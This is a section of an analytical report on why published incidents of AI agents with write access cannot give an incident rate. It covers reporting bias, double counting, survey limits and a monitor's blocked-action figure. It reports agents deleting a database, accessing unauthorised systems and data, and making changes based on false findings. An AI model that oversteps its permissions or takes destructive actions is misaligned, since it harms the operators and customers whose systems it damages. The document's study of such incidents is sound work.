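### Why published incidents can't give a rate

The rate of such incidents can't be calculated, because there is no complete count of them and no public source records how often agents with write access run. The six incidents became public for reasons that had little to do with how common such incidents are. Lemkin and Crane were customers who were free to complain and had audiences. The Kiro and Meta cases reached the press through unnamed sources or internal documents. Amazon described the wiki mistake only when responding to a newspaper.

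The published cases don't show how often agents with write access cause incidents, because both the number of unpublished incidents and the total number of runs are unknown. In an invented example, five incidents become public in a year in which these agents make 10 million runs. If those were the only incidents, the rate would be one in 2 million runs. If companies had kept 99 of every 100 incidents private, there would have been 500, and the rate would be one in 20,000. If there were only five incidents but agents had made a billion runs, the rate would be one in 200 million. The highest of these rates is 10,000 times the lowest.

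The number of known incidents depends on the source. The *Financial Times* reported two outages at AWS that involved AI tools. Amazon accepts that one of them affected customers but says AI didn't cause it, so a list based on Amazon's account might include neither. At its online store, Amazon counts one incident involving AI, though an early internal document had described a pattern.

Public databases don't solve this, because they largely depend on the same press reports. The Meta case is in both the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1471*, and the OECD's collection, so adding the two together would count it twice. Details also vary between reports. The Verge and ITPro call SEV1 Meta's second-highest severity rating, while Information Age calls it the highest.

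The published cases are also skewed towards dramatic damage. A deleted database is more likely to be written up than a missing line in a log, and mistakes usually go unpublished when an engineer rejects the change in review or closes the false ticket.

ITPro cites research by SailPoint, a company that sells tools for controlling access, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said that they had accessed inappropriate data. Survey percentages like these don't show how often agents do this, because a company where it happened once in a million runs would count the same as one where it happened every day. The questions also concern agents that exceeded their access, so the answers wouldn't include an agent that made a wrong change within its permissions.

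Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 is better in that it has a known total. But it counts actions a monitor stopped, some of which may have been harmless, and leaves out any harmful ones the monitor let through. To measure the risk from false findings, a company would have to record every change its agents made to live systems, the reason given for each, and whether that reason later proved false. Engineers would also need to recheck a random sample of the changes that caused no trouble, since an unnecessary security fix can stay in place for months without anyone asking whether the flaw was real.
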